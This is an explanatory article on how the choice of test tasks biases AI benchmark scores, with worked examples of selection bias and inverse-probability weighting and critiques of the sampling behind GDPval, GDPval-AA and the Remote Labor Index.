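# Representative task sampling in AI evaluation

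## Why the choice of test tasks distorts measured AI ability

Researchers and companies use benchmarks to measure what AI systems can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as 500 programming problems with a hidden program that checks each solution. The main result is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. Readers take this score as evidence about programming in general, or about programmers' daily work, so they are inferring from a sample of tasks to tasks outside the test. Survey statisticians have argued for more than a century about when such inferences hold. Representative task sampling applies their answers to AI tests by choosing tasks so that the score estimates how well a model does on a stated body of work.

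Statisticians' sampling terms apply to test tasks with little change. The *target population* is the full set of tasks the tester wants to draw a conclusion about, such as every question that customers put to a bank's help desk in one year. The *sampling frame* is the list or classification from which the tester actually draws. For the help desk, this might be the log of written chats, which leaves out customers who telephoned. For GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, it is a classification of occupations. In a *probability sample*, every task in the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. A lottery that picks 300 chats out of 30,000 gives each chat one chance in a hundred. The chances can differ between tasks as long as the tester records them. For example, she might want one in ten of the fraud complaints and one in two hundred of the password resets.

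*Selection bias* is the error that arises when a task's chance of entering a test, or a result's chance of publication, depends on how AI performs on it. Suppose the bank's staff save a chat only when the AI assistant has botched it. A test made from the saved chats will make the assistant look much worse than it is, and saving more chats in the same way will not correct the error. Pollsters learned in 1936 that a large sample does not remove selection bias. An American magazine, the *Literary Digest*, mailed a questionnaire to ten million people from telephone directories, lists of car owners and voter rolls. About two million replied, and 57% of them favoured Alf Landon for president, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 61% of the vote. Kalton (2023), in *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling*, attributes much of the error to the wealth of the people on the lists and of those who replied.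 Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, notes a competing explanation, that the error came mainly from differences between those who replied and those who did not.

Two practices in AI testing bias scores in opposite directions. *Failure hunting* means choosing test tasks because current models fail them. Branford and Kraft (2026) write in *The Benchmark Trap* that once models solve the established benchmarks too easily, researchers create harder ones, such as the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Adversarial filtering automates failure hunting by testing a model on every candidate question and discarding the ones it answers correctly. *Showcase selection* means reporting mainly the tasks or runs on which a model did well, as when a company films forty attempts by a robot and publishes the best three. Branford and Kraft's example is Meta's Llama 4, released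 in 2025. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the team had run different models on different benchmarks to improve the numbers.

Either habit can distort a single score, but the damage is worse for a *capability profile*, which is a model's success rates by kind of task, such as 80% on bookkeeping and 60% on drafting contracts. People use these profiles to judge *jaggedness*, which is how unevenly a model performs across kinds of task, relative to what people would expect. A model that proves a hard theorem but miscounts the chairs in a photograph is jagged, because a person who could do the first could nearly always do the second. If testers in different fields choose tasks by different habits, part of the unevenness in the profile comes from how they chose the tasks.

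### A worked example with two fields

A model that can solve 80 of 100 tasks in field A and 60 of 100 in field B can get very different scores depending on how the test tasks are chosen. If a tester looking for failures keeps every task the model fails and one in ten of those it solves, field A has 20 failures and 8 successes, for a score of 29%, and field B has 40 failures and 6 successes, for a score of 13%. If a tester assembling a showcase keeps every success and one in ten failures, the model scores 80 out of 82 (98%) in field A and 60 out of 64 (94%) in field B.

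| How the tasks were chosen | Score in A | Score in B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Failures hunted in both fields | 29% | 13% | 16 points |
| Successes showcased in both fields | 98% | 94% | 4 points |
| A showcased, failures hunted in B | 98% | 13% | 85 points |
| Failures hunted in A, B showcased | 29% | 94% | −65 points |

The model is the same in every row. When the filters differ between the fields, a 20-point gap can grow to 85 points or reverse, so that the weaker field looks far stronger. A showcase in both fields nearly erases the real gap. Selection bias can therefore hide real jaggedness or create the appearance of it.

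The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the number of successes per failure. If the model's true success rate is *p*, and the tester keeps successes at rate *s* and failures at rate *f*, the measured rate is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

which amounts to multiplying the true odds by *s*/*f*. Field A has odds of 4 and field B odds of 1.5. Failure hunting at these rates divides both by ten, and showcasing multiplies both by ten. One filter across both fields therefore leaves their order intact, and A's odds remain about 2.7 times B's. With a showcase in A and a failure hunt in B, that ratio becomes a hundred times too large. Nobody has to intend this. It is enough that academics in one field keep writing harder tests while companies in another publish their best demonstrations, and that a reader then sets the two numbers side by side.

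Failure hunting also distorts comparisons between models. A second model with the same 80% success rate in field A, but whose failures are unrelated to the first model's, would still score about 80% on the 28 tasks that the failure hunter kept, while the first model would score 29%. Real models tend to fail on some of the same tasks, which narrows the difference, but a ranking from such a test still partly depends on which model's failures were used to select the tasks.

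### Weighting by the chance of inclusion

A tester who knows each task's chance of being included in the sample can correct for uneven selection. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) introduced the method, which weights each sampled task by the inverse of that chance. A task with a one-in-ten chance of inclusion therefore counts ten times. If task *k* has outcome *y*ₖ and inclusion chance πₖ, the estimated total for the population is the sum of *y*ₖ/πₖ over the sampled tasks.

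In the failure hunter's test of field A, each of the 8 successes counts ten times and each of the 20 failures once. That gives 80 successes against 20 failures, or 80%. In field B, the 6 successes become 60, against 40 failures, so the estimate is 60%. Counting each failure in the showcase ten times and each success once gives the same estimates. These corrections require no assumptions about what the tasks are like, which Kalton considers the main attraction of probability sampling.

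The recovery is exact here only because the example kept 8 of the 80 successes. A one-in-ten lottery would keep 8 on average, but it could keep 5, which would make the weighted estimate for field A 71%, or 11, which would make it 85%. Large weights magnify this random variation, and when the chances of inclusion are very small, the estimate varies so much that statisticians have devised corrections. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling*, for example, adjusts the smallest chances before weighting to reduce the overall error.

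A more serious problem is that test builders seldom know each task's chance of selection. Suppose the failure hunter in field A believed she was keeping one success in ten but actually kept one in five. Her test holds 16 successes and 20 failures, the weights turn these into 160 and 20, and the estimate comes out at 89%, too high instead of too low. An author who drops a draft question because she guesses that a model would solve it leaves no record of how likely she was to keep it. Weights also cannot correct for tasks that had no chance of selection. A strict adversarial filter that removes every task the model solves leaves 20 failures in field A, 40 in field B and a score of zero in both. Zero times any weight is still zero, so weighting cannot recover the difference between the fields. Nor can it recover tasks missing from the frame, like the telephone calls to the bank. Kalton calls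 this noncoverage and thinks survey researchers often underestimate its extent.

Outside information can sometimes correct part of the bias in an unrepresentative sample. Kalton cites a reanalysis of the *Literary Digest* poll that reweighted the replies by how people said they had voted in 1932. The reweighted results showed the correct winner but still greatly underestimated Roosevelt's vote.

### Four meanings of "representative"

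Test builders often call their tasks representative without saying in what sense. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller studied the word's use in scientific and everyday writing in a series of papers from 1979 and 1980, and found conflicting meanings. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, count nine interpretations in those papers. One is simply a claim that the data are good, with no reason given. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, find that AI researchers still use the word this way. As a warning, they cite ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers long assumed that a good result on it meant good results on other image recognition tasks.

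Four of the other meanings matter for AI tests, and a small example shows how much they differ. Suppose that 70% of an office's tasks are emails, 25% are spreadsheets and 5% are contracts, and that a model succeeds on 90% of the emails, 60% of the spreadsheets and 20% of the contracts. Its success rate across all the office's tasks is 79%.

A sample can be representative because it is *typical*. The tester picks ordinary cases, here emails, and the model scores 90%. A sample can also be representative because it is *varied*, with every kind of task present, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call coverage. With equal numbers of each kind, the model scores 57%. A sample can also be a *miniature* of the whole, with tasks in the same proportions as in the office's work, and then the expected score is 79%. Finally, the tester can choose tasks at *random*. The expected score is again 79%, but any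 one sample can be misleading, and a random sample of twenty tasks will contain no contracts more than a third of the time.

A miniature, meaning a sample chosen to resemble the population, can match it on everything the sampler checked and on little else. For decades, many statisticians thought miniatures were the safest choice. Kalton recounts how two Italian statisticians, Gini and Galvani, picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that their averages on seven characteristics agreed with the national census. The sample often matched the census poorly on other characteristics. Neyman (1934) used the case as evidence in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, the paper that turned most official statisticians towards random selection.

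Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling method rather than to the individual sample, as Chasalow and Levy (2021) point out in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*. A lopsided sample can therefore come from a representative method if the sampler knows each item's chance of being selected. This leads to the most useful definition for AI tests, in which a *representative sample* is one whose results, after any weighting, estimate those of the target population. The 28 tasks chosen by the tester looking for failures meet this definition if she picked the successes at random and recorded the rate at which she sampled them. An equal split of emails, spreadsheets and contracts also meets it if the tester weights each group by its real share, as in stratified sampling.

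Zhao disagrees with the emphasis on chance. He argues that true random draws are rare in the social sciences, and that researchers would do better to balance a sample on every feature that matters, however they obtained it. In AI testing, tasks cannot refuse to take part as people can, but complete lists of real work are harder to find than lists of people. Where no list exists, balancing may be all a tester can do, and how representative the sample is then depends on whether she balanced it on the right features.

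### Sampling situations as well as people

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) accused his colleagues of "double standards" because they carefully sampled the people in their experiments but not the objects and situations they presented to them. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, illustrates the charge with studies of how accurately people judge character. The experimenters would recruit fifty to several hundred judges and have them all assess the same person. Such a study supports a conclusion about how people in general judge that one person, but the experimenters drew conclusions about how people judge others in general.

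Brunswik's remedy was to sample situations too. In a study of size perception published in 1944, he used a sample of everyday situations instead of a laboratory display. Hoffrage and Hertwig quote his assessment that the sample was perhaps not perfectly representative of life, but more so "than any laboratory design could hope to be". An AI benchmark has the same structure as the character studies. Running fifty models on one convenient set of questions shows a good deal about how those models compare on those questions, but it doesn't make the questions a better sample.

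Hammond records two objections from experimental psychologists. The first is that nobody can sample situations. He replies that recordings and simulations make it steadily easier, and that a sampler must begin by stating which features of a situation matter, as pollsters do with age and sex. The second is that experimenters do not want to generalise, only to learn what happens under the conditions that test their hypothesis. Hammond regarded this as an impasse. For AI tests, the second objection is sometimes sound. A developer looking for bugs, or a safety tester asking whether a model can carry out a dangerous procedure even once, needs to find a case, not estimate a rate. The objection no longer holds when someone quotes the success rate from such a test as the model's ability in the field.

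McClelland (1999) warns in *Representative and Efficient Designs* that representative designs often need a great many cases to give precise estimates.

### How test builders choose tasks in practice

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on current practice. It reviews 445 language model benchmarks from the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024. 29 expert reviewers coded the papers with a common questionnaire, which included a question about how the tasks were selected. Many benchmarks combined several methods, so the share that used a given method at all is much larger than the share that relied on it alone.

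| Method | What the authors did | Used at all | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Took a dataset that was readily available | 39.3% | 12.3% |
| Targeted | Defined a space of tasks and picked items from it deliberately | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion | Kept the items that met stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random | Defined a space of tasks and drew items by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

The 39.3% is the sum of two figures in the results: 12.3% of benchmarks used only convenience sampling, and "another 27.0%" used it in part. A later passage of the review gives 27.0% as the total, apparently by mistake.

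Convenience sampling can distort a score even when the people choosing the tasks haven't looked at how models perform on them. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its question writers choose numbers that are manageable by hand, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to its performance with larger numbers. Random sampling doesn't fully solve the problem, because the sample represents only the set of tasks that the benchmark's creators defined. One benchmark that used random sampling drew informal passages from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, to test how well models rewrite them in academic prose. The sample supports conclusions about passages in that database, but a claim about academic editing in general would need further argument.

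Bean and colleagues found that complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-language request, were rarer still, appearing in fewer than 10% of the benchmarks. Constructed tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe, appeared in 40.7% and were the only kind used in 28.5%. Another 36.9% used tasks the review calls "representative", such as exam-style science questions. Here the word has yet another meaning, which implies nothing about how the questions were sampled.

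These percentages are rough. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, they agreed 68% of the time on the average question but only 38% on the sampling method and 32% on how realistic the tasks were, both not much better than chance. The review also acknowledges its own noncoverage problem, since it misses tests that companies release without submitting them to a conference. Even so, if the figure for complete real-world tasks is roughly right, fewer than one in ten of these benchmarks can have combined such tasks with a random draw.

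## GDPval: building a test from occupational statistics

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 as a test of paid professional work, naming it after gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. Its builders started from national statistics on sectors, wages and occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues describe each step of the construction in *GDPval*, so readers can check which steps follow the rules of survey sampling.

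The test has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. Each task is a request, often with reference files, and the model must hand in a finished piece of work such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. OpenAI has made 220 of the tasks public, five per occupation, and its 2025 results come from this subset.

### From sectors to occupations

GDPval covers the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, which together make up about 76% of GDP. Construction and agriculture are among the sectors that fell below 5%. GDPval assigns each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, ranks the occupations in each sector by total wages, and takes the top five that are mainly digital. Retail trade had only four, so the total is 44 occupations.

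GDPval's builders decided which occupations were digital using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists task statements for each occupation. Counter and rental clerks, for example, have sixteen statements, including "Explain rental fees, policies, and procedures". O*NET also has survey ratings of how frequent, important and relevant each task is. The builders had GPT-4o label each statement 1 for digital or knowledge work and 0 for manual or physical work. To weight the tasks, they divided each rating by its maximum, averaged the three ratings for each task, and scaled the averages to add up to one within each occupation. An occupation's digital score is the total weight of its tasks labelled 1, and occupations needed a score of at least 0.60 to count as digital.

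Counter and rental clerks scored 0.64. GPT-4o labelled advising customers on the use and care of merchandise as digital, but greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as manual. The advice task has a weight of 6.5%, so labelling it manual would have lowered the clerks' score to 0.57 and excluded them from the test. Only recreation workers, at 0.625, were closer to the threshold, and the other 42 occupations scored above 0.70. Labelling errors therefore matter little for the occupations on the list, though an error may have excluded some occupations just below the threshold.

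GDPval uses "digital" loosely, counting any task that GPT-4o judged to be knowledge work. On this measure, registered nurses score 0.81 and police supervisors 0.76. The test tasks, however, had to be done mainly on a computer. GDPval's nursing tasks therefore cover the paperwork of nursing, and a model's good score on them is weak evidence of how well it would do the rest of a nurse's work.

OpenAI explains in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) that it chose the 60% threshold to focus on occupations where AI could have the greatest effect on productivity. An expectation about AI therefore helped define the target population. This is legitimate as long as the population is described accurately, as self-contained computer work in 44 well-paid or populous occupations. Quoting the score as a result about the economy is misleading.

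None of these steps involves chance. Statisticians call this method cut-off sampling, in which the sampler takes the largest units and excludes the rest. It works well when the large units account for most of the total, as they often do in business surveys, but no weighting can make the results represent the occupations below the cut-off.

Every occupation supplies 30 tasks, although general and operations managers earn $477 billion a year in total and concierges earn $1.8 billion. Weighting the results by total wages could correct this imbalance. The totals in the table are sums of the wage figures that Patwardhan and colleagues list for the chosen occupations.

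| Sector | Share of US GDP | Wages of chosen occupations | Share of those wages | Share of test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 13.8% | $62 billion | 2% | 11% |
| Government | 11.3% | $118 billion | 4% | 11% |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | $199 billion | 7% | 11% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 8.1% | $741 billion | 25% | 11% |
| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | $586 billion | 20% | 11% |
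| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | $407 billion | 14% | 11% |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | $583 billion | 19% | 9% |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | $259 billion | 9% | 11% |
| Information | 5.4% | $36 billion | 1% | 11% |

The headline results weight every task equally, so the work of film editors and journalists counts as much as that of software developers and lawyers. Suppose a model matched the experts on 60% of tasks in professional services, health care and retail, and on 40% everywhere else. It would score 46% with equal weights and 53% with wage weights. Since the wage totals are public, anyone with the results by occupation could make this correction.

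### O*NET as a sampling frame

O*NET is useful as a sampling frame for AI tests because its compilers described each occupation's work without regard to how well models perform. The list itself therefore does not favor tasks that models fail at or tasks they do well. However, it lists kinds of task, and a sampler needs individual tasks. One statement about preparing rental forms covers every form that any clerk fills in, simple or complicated, and O*NET does not record how many there are.

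The frequency ratings only partly fill the gap. They run from 1 for a task that workers perform yearly or less to 7 for one they perform hourly or more. If an hourly task and a yearly task both score 80% of the maximum on importance and relevance, GDPval's formula gives the hourly task about one and a half times the weight, although a full-time worker performs it some 2,000 times as often. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency scale consists of categories, and treat it as a rough guide to a task's relative importance. The scale is good enough for sorting occupations into digital and physical, but it could not show what share of a clerk's work consists of rental forms.

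A tester could still use O*NET to draw a probability sample by picking task statements at random, then picking workers at random and asking each one for their most recent piece of work that fitted the statement. In GDPval, experts instead brought tasks from their own experience, and the team mapped those tasks to O*NET statements afterwards. GDPval therefore used O*NET as the frame for choosing occupations, but only as a checklist for the tasks within them.

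### How tasks entered the test

OpenAI recruited its experts through job postings and direct outreach, and accepted about one applicant in ten. Applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The experts averaged 14 years of experience, and most were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. The tasks thus come from people who have done unusually well in their occupations, and whose work may differ from that of an ordinary job holder.

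These experts chose which pieces of their work to turn into tasks, so nobody can calculate the probability that a given piece was chosen. A lawyer looking back over fifteen years for a good example will more easily think of a memo with a clear brief and a finished document than of an afternoon of phone calls. Confidentiality narrowed the choice further, because OpenAI told contributors to leave out private and proprietary information. They replaced any that remained with realistic fiction. The Remote Labor Index, by contrast, takes its tasks from freelance projects.

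OpenAI's models then screened every submission. They flagged tasks that did not belong to the occupation, were not mainly computer work, had no files attached or looked too simple, such as those that would take about five minutes. Experts could overrule the flags. At least three people, and on average five, also reviewed each task. One reviewer from the same occupation judged whether the task was representative and whether a colleague could complete it from the materials supplied.

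Patwardhan and colleagues excluded from GDPval any work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, personally identifiable information, proprietary software, or communication between people. A large part of the work in most office jobs has at least one of these features.

GDPval does not select tasks for model failure, which is a clear improvement on adversarial filtering. The experts' pay did not depend on how models performed, and the review process that Patwardhan and colleagues describe has no step that removes a task because a model solved it. The choice of tasks can still bias the scores. Models did best on the shortest GDPval tasks, so screening out five-minute jobs probably makes the scores lower than they would be on real work. Tasks that depend on a conversation with a client or knowledge of the firm are probably harder for a model than self-contained ones, so leaving them out probably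 makes the scores higher. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate neither effect, so it is unclear whether GDPval overstates or understates how well models do on real work.

### Coverage figures and expert ratings

Patwardhan and colleagues support the claim of broad coverage by counting the O*NET categories that the 220 public tasks touch.

| O*NET category | Number in O*NET, as the paper counts it | Number in the public tasks | Coverage |
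|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 35 | 25 | 71% |
| Work activities | 41 | 26 | 63% |
| Occupational tasks | 1,470 | 208 | 14% |

The percentages differ because some types of category are broader than others. Work activities, such as "Getting Information", apply across occupations, so a modest number of tasks can touch most of them. The task statements are much narrower. The abstract's claim that GDPval covers the majority of work activities is correct, but work activities are one of the broad types. The full task set is six times as large and presumably covers more of the statements.

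These figures also count a category as covered if a single task involves it. They therefore measure variety, and would be the same if one statement accounted for a hundred tasks and the others for one each. The proportions also matter for a score that estimates performance on real work.

The other evidence comes from experts, who scored each task from 1 to 5 for how well it represents their occupation's work. The average was 4.50 for the public tasks and 4.43 for the full set, and the median was 5 in both. These ratings are good evidence that the tasks are realistic, but they don't make the tasks a probability sample. Each rating describes a single task, while statistical representativeness depends on how all the tasks were chosen. If an office mostly writes emails and occasionally drafts a contract, a test made entirely of ordinary emails would earn top ratings on every item and still include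 no contracts.

The ratings also partly reflect the review process. Reviewers sent tasks back until they met a standard that included representativeness, and most reviewers came from the pool of experts who wrote the tasks. This process should produce high ratings whether or not the set as a whole represents the occupation.

Another objection is that typical tasks differ between experts in the same occupation. A patent lawyer and a divorce lawyer could each submit ordinary work that has almost nothing in common. The minimum was five experts per occupation, so a few people's specialities can shape which tasks represent lawyers in the test, and several tasks by one writer tend to be similar. OpenAI replies that it deliberately recruited a range of experts, such as lawyers from different practice areas and from firms of different sizes. Patwardhan and colleagues still call the dataset a limited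 first cut of knowledge work, and OpenAI plans to add occupations, industries and more interactive tasks.

The spread of experts makes the set more varied, but it doesn't determine how much of each speciality to include. That would require figures on how lawyers divide their time, and O*NET lacks the necessary detail. The research group Epoch AI describes GDPval more modestly, as "well-specified tasks drawn from selected real-world occupations", which fairly reflects what the method supports. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject the whole approach in *GDPx*, calling it a mistake to base a general-purpose benchmark on shares of GDP or on O*NET.

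### Blind comparisons with experts in 2025

GDPval is graded by expert comparison rather than against an answer key. An expert from the occupation looks at the request, the reference files and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by the professional who wrote the task, then judges which is better or declares a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every public task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes named itself.

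Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the 2025 results. Experts judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be as good as the human's or better. Models had improved quickly. The paper's cost analysis lists a win rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in spring 2024, and 39.0% for GPT-5, released in summer 2025. Each comparison used one professional's work, so "parity with experts" here means parity with the professionals OpenAI selected.

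Results varied by sector. The strongest models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model had a low win rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that results varied even more by file type. Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files, 46% on PDFs and 45% on Excel files, but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%.

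Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the occupations and kinds of task that call for plain text differ from those that call for slides or spreadsheets. The dip on plain text could therefore come from those differences and have little to do with the format, especially since it would be strange for language models to be worst at producing text. A capability profile can look jagged for this reason even when no one has picked tasks by their outcome.

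Win rates also fell steadily as tasks grew longer, with the best results on tasks of up to two hours, so the lengths of the sampled tasks matter. The paper gives two average lengths for the public set, 404 minutes (6.7 hours) in the cost analysis and 9.49 hours in the summary table. The table is more useful here because it also gives the spread. Half of the tasks took five hours or less, a quarter took under 2.4 hours, and the longest took 100 hours.

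Real work may well contain a larger share of short tasks than GDPval does. A model that wins or ties on 60% of short tasks and 40% of longer ones would score 45%, just below parity, if a quarter of the tasks were short, and 55% if three quarters were. GDPval could not check its mix against real work because O*NET does not record how long tasks take.

A win rate treats all losses alike, so OpenAI asked other experts to rate a subset of GPT-5's losing deliverables. They most often rated the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, meaning the work was dangerously wrong or harmful. In another 23% of cases, the new expert preferred the model's work.

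In its announcement, OpenAI also reported that models could do the tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, but noted that this excluded human oversight. The paper estimates how much time oversight adds. An expert needed 109 minutes on average to assess a deliverable, and would have to do the task herself whenever the model's version fell short. At GPT-5's win rate of 39.0%, a task would take about 360 minutes on average, compared with 404 without the model, reducing the speedup from 90-fold to 1.12-fold.

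### Instructions and graders

GDPval's requests include almost everything a worker needs to know. Experts rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified, with instructions about as clear as they would expect at work. But OpenAI lists this level of detail as a limitation, because professionals often have to work out what the task is before starting it. A lawyer, for example, may need to talk to the client before deciding that a brief is the right document.

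Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the detail helps by shortening the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The short versions left out where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Human experts graded GPT-5's work on these versions lower, mainly because the model struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the public set, so its win rates don't match the main results. It is still direct evidence that the way the tasks were written, separate from the choice of occupations, raised the scores.

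Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries to get good work out of the model. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer raised its score by up to 6.1 percentage points. In a separate experiment, the score rose by about five points when a prompt told the model to check its files carefully and it could make four attempts and submit the best.

The graders are another source of error. Patwardhan and colleagues score a grader's verdict as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts *H*₁ and *H*₂ is 1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|. Two human experts reached 71% agreement on average, and an automated grader built on GPT-5 reached 66% with the humans. Two graders who each picked a winner by coin toss would agree 50% of the time, so these figures are only 21 and 16 percentage points above chance.

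Suppose every comparison had a right answer and there were no ties. Then 71% agreement between experts would mean that each expert picks the wrong side about 18% of the time. A model that deserved to win 30% of comparisons would appear to win 37%, because more of its losses would be marked as wins than the reverse. Such noise pulls every score towards 50%, which is also the score that people read as parity. Some of the disagreement is surely legitimate difference in taste, and experts agreed more about weaker models, so the correction differs between models. Even so, scores near 50% need careful reading, and comparisons between strong models are the least reliable.

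### GDPval and GDPval-AA in late 2026

The 47.6% result is now more than a year old, and OpenAI no longer reports a GDPval score with every major model. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the GPT-6 Astra announcement did not include one. OpenAI still uses the test in its economic research. Its *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compares GDPval gains with growth in business use by department. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments between GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval and the growth in each department's share of requests to frontier models.

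The positive correlation is weak evidence that GDPval measures something that matters at work. It would account for about 12% of the variation between departments, and with only 19 departments, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship.

The main source for current scores is GDPval-AA, a version run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It keeps the 220 public tasks but replaces the human comparison with an AI judge. Models work as agents, with a code environment and web search, and may take up to 250 steps. The judge then compares two models' submissions for the same task without knowing which model made which. Artificial Analysis picks the judge for each comparison from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. It turns the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The gap between two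 ratings predicts how often one model beats the other.

This changes what the score means, because OpenAI's original measure compares a model with a professional, while GDPval-AA compares it with other models. An earlier version anchored the scale to human professional work, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The current version, 2.1, instead fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points. A model rated 1850 therefore usually beats DeepSeek's, but the rating doesn't measure whether an expert would prefer either model's work to her own.

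Ratings from different versions aren't comparable either. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 led the first version with 1428 points, when Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge. The higher ratings on today's scale don't measure progress since then.

AI judges have their own bias. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their automated grader agreed less with humans on work by capable OpenAI models, consistent with other evidence that models favour their own answers. Artificial Analysis reduces this risk by using a panel of judges from three companies. Some risk remains because those companies' models compete on the leaderboard with models from firms that have no judge on the panel.

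In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* had these entries at the top, with an older model in fifteenth place for comparison:

| Rank | Model and effort setting | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 1866 | 1840–1892 |
| 2 | Muse Wonder Full (max) | 1857 | 1832–1882 |
| 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | 1829–1883 |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (max) | 1838 | 1815–1861 |
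| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (extra high) | 1836 | 1814–1858 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1830 | 1803–1857 |
| 7 | Qwen4 Max | 1809 | 1785–1833 |
| 15 | Claude Opus 5 (max) | 1730 | 1712–1748 |

The test still separates generations of models, but it no longer separates the leaders from each other. The top entry is 136 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, released in July, which on the standard Elo scale means it should win about 69% of their comparisons. The intervals of the top six entries all overlap, and the first should beat the sixth only about 55% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 drops 77 points when it runs one effort setting below its maximum, which is twice the gap between first and sixth place.

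Some of the progress may also be specific to these tasks. The 220 requests and their files have been public since 2025, so developers can train models on them. OpenAI reported in 2025 that extra training had improved an experimental version of GPT-5 on GDPval. A sample becomes less representative of the wider body of work after developers tune their models to it, however carefully its builders chose the tasks.

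Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA from its Intelligence Index, the average it uses to rank models overall, in version 5.0 and now runs it as a standalone test. The index's largest knowledge-work component is now AA-Briefcase, in which models work on projects that would take several weeks and involve thousands of source files. Its 91 tasks come from four business scenarios, compared with 44 occupations for GDPval.

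## The Remote Labor Index: building a test from freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, a month after GDPval. Its 240 projects are mostly jobs that a client had already paid a freelancer to do. One project is to make five short 3D animations of a pair of earbuds, and another is to make a browser game in which falling objects merge. The AI agent receives the project brief and the client's files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered.

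Finished jobs have an advantage over tasks written for a test, because the client defined the work before anyone thought of giving it to an AI. The testers still have to choose which jobs to include, and that choice can bias the score.

### From 64 categories to 240 projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) rejected O*NET as a sampling frame because they found its categories too general for freelance projects. They instead used Upwork, an online freelance marketplace that sorts jobs into 64 categories.

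The Remote Labor Index first excluded categories of freelance work that did not suit a standard test, such as those needing physical work, a team or conversation with the client. The number of categories left is unclear because the main text gives 43, an appendix gives 45, and the appendix's list of 18 exclusions would leave 46.

The researchers posted a job on Upwork for each eligible category and hired freelancers to provide samples of past work. The 358 freelancers supplied 550 projects, at an average price of $41. Reviewers then removed projects that had missing materials, depended on human interaction, or had files that would not open in the evaluators' web viewer. That left 240 projects in 23 categories. About 20 eligible categories, including bookkeeping and database administration, have no projects.

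Mazeika and colleagues also count projects by source: 207 from the job posts, 7 from custom commissions and categories outside Upwork's list, and 33 from work found online and used with permission. These add up to 247. A final round of removals may explain the difference from the paper's stated total, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

The Remote Labor Index collected these projects without random sampling. Each freelancer decided whether the fee was high enough to take part and which past job to sell, and could sell only work they had the rights to. The set therefore probably contains few confidential jobs and many polished portfolio pieces. Nobody can calculate the probability that a given Upwork job was included, so inverse-probability weights can't be used to correct the sample.

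### How closely the projects resemble Upwork's

Scale AI wrote in its announcement that each project represents "a true distribution" of self-contained, valuable tasks. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter *AISN #76* that the projects are "designed to be representative of real remote work". Mazeika and colleagues call the set of projects "highly representative", though they also list kinds of remote work that it leaves out.

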